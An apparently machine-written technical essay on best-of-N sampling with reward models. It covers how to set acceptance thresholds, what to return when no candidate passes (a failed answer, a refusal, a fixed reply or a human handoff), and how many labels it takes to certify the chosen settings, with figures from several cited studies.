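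A graded score gives a second reason to raise the threshold with N, because the best of many bad candidates may score well by luck. An ordinary reward model can't set such a threshold by itself, because it learns from comparisons between answers. It can rank them, but no particular score marks an answer as good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a reward model on comparisons in which the labeler could also reject every answer. If an answer's score is R, the odds that a labeler prefers it to rejecting everything are e^R, so a score above zero means the answer is more likely acceptable than not.

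They set the threshold using hard prompts, for which acceptable answers are rare. Suppose 2% of draws on such prompts score above zero. The best of 32 draws then scores above zero 48% of the time. Bringing that back to 2% requires a threshold that only about one draw in 1,600 exceeds. In their experiment, the threshold rose from 0.260 for 4 draws to 0.748 for 32.

The experiment was small. Gemma-3-270M, a very small, older open model, continued movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier stood in for human labelers. With a threshold of zero, the reward model approved 104 unacceptable answers with one draw and 210 with best-of-32. Drawing two batches of 16, with a raised threshold after each, cut the 210 by 70%, to 63. The average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

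The share of approved answers that were acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. Combined with the 70% drop, this implies that the stricter system also approved about a third fewer acceptable answers. The absolute counts are doubtful, because 210 errors at 88% precision would require 1,750 approved answers, but Rho and Lee report only 1,000 test prompts.

### What to return when nothing passes

The simplest fallback is to return a failed candidate anyway. A rejection multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by (1 − t)/(1 − f), which is about 0.105 for the running example. At p = 0.5, a failed candidate is right 9.5% of the time, and at p = 0.1 about 1%. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, returning a failed candidate can only help, and choosing the one with the highest graded score may improve the odds. It is a bad choice when wrong answers do serious harm. In safety screening,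 a failed candidate is often harmless. At p = 0.99, it is unsafe about 9% of the time, which is about 160 times the rate for a passing answer.

Abstaining has its own value, which may not be zero. Call it a, on the scale where a good answer is worth 1. The system should then return a passing answer only if

P > (a + c)/(1 + c).

*Odds Law* (2026) gives an equivalent version, known as Chow's rule. If a right answer carries no penalty, the system should answer when the probability that its answer is right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error.

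If a refusal frustrates the user and carries a penalty of 0.5, the required precision at c = 4 falls from 80% to 70%, and a third attempt becomes worthwhile in the mix above. A refusal used as a fallback should stay out of the candidate pool because it might displace a useful answer.

A fixed reply, such as a helpline number or a link to official guidance, is a variation on refusal. People can review it in advance, so its safety doesn't depend on the check. But it doesn't change with the question, so it is most useful when the prompts with no passing answer share a theme.

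Rho and Lee suggest handing the prompt to a human agent in settings such as customer service. This can be the most valuable fallback, but the cap on draws determines how many prompts people receive. In the mix above, a cap of two sends them 58% of all prompts, and about three-quarters of those are hard.

A good fallback also raises the precision required to answer automatically. If a human decision is worth 0.5 after its cost, the required precision at c = 4 is 90%. Even an answer that passes on the first draw has only an 86% chance of being correct, so a system that stops at the first pass should send every prompt to a person. A system that draws ten candidates could still answer automatically whenever at least four pass.

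### How many labels it takes to certify a choice

If a designer fixes the settings in advance, a small number of labels can show that passing answers meet the required precision. Suppose the target is 80%, and someone labels 50 passing answers, each from a different randomly chosen prompt. If 45 or more are right, the true precision exceeds 80% with 95% confidence. A designer who tries ten settings and keeps the best has ten chances to pass by luck. A simple correction allows each setting a tenth of the error probability, so the best setting needs 48 right answers out of 50.

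The same problem arises when a designer picks the best N from a curve of accuracy against N. Because the designer chooses after seeing the whole curve, the uncertainty range has to hold for every N at once. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) certified such a curve to within 3.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, for 100 multiple-choice questions and every N up to 64. They generated answers with gpt-6-luna and scored them by the average log-probability the model gave to its own text.

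| Method | Generated answers | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed-size test | 192,000 | $4.61 |
| Sarkar and Baichoo's paired method | 79,133 | $1.91 |

The paired method covers every question in each round, so differences in difficulty between questions add no uncertainty. It measures the remaining randomness by comparing two fresh runs on the same question. It stops drawing samples for large values of N once it has settled the results for those values.

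The method needed only 6,160 labels, because the selected answer changes only when a new candidate scores higher than all earlier ones. If there are no ties, the kth candidate does so with probability 1/k, so a run of 64 candidates needs about 4.7 labels on average. With a pass/fail score, a run needs at most two labels, one for the first candidate and one for the first pass. Many of the multiple-choice answers were identical, so the method had to grade only 256 distinct ones.

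Accuracy rose from 73.6% with one draw to 76.7% with 64, a gain about as large as the margin of error. Choosing the number of draws with the highest lower limit on accuracy guarantees a result within 6.25 points of the best, which is a weak guarantee when the total gain is only about 3 points. Halving the margin would quadruple the sampling needed to account for random variation within questions.

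The certificate also covers only those 100 questions. Extending it to new questions of the same kind, with a further 5% chance of error, adds about 20 points to the margin. Reducing that addition to 3.1 points would take about 4,000 questions.

Some designers already have labeled answers from ordinary use, typically one per prompt. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate best-of-N's accuracy from such records. They draw extra unlabeled answers to each prompt to find where the labeled one ranks, then weight it by how often best-of-N would return it relative to a single draw. They also use a separate model to predict whether the other answers are right, and use the labeled answers to correct that model's errors.

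A large N requires many labels, because best-of-N mostly returns answers from the very top of the range and few labeled answers rank that high. For a graded score without ties, n labels carry about as much information as 2n/N labels on answers that best-of-N selected. With 3,973 grade-school math problems and N = 256, this gives 31, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25. A pass/fail score needs far fewer labels, because best-of-N can make passing answers at most 1/s times as common, where s is the pass rate. If s were 13.5% on every prompt, the same 3,973 labels would carry as much information as at least about 540 labels on selected answers, however large N became.

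One method chooses N, the number of answers to sample, by calculating a lower confidence limit on each N's improvement over a single draw. It picks the N with the highest limit, or a single draw if no limit is above zero. In the hardest case, with the small open model Qwen3.5-4B and the weak reward model OASST, a single draw was best. Picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy did worse than a single draw in 73% of trials, compared with 14% for the confidence-limit rule. That is still well above the intended 5%, which the method guarantees only as the number of labels grows. The rule also gives up some improvement when the reward model is good. With Gemma-2-2B and a Skywork reward model, the average gain fell from 22.9 points to 20.6.
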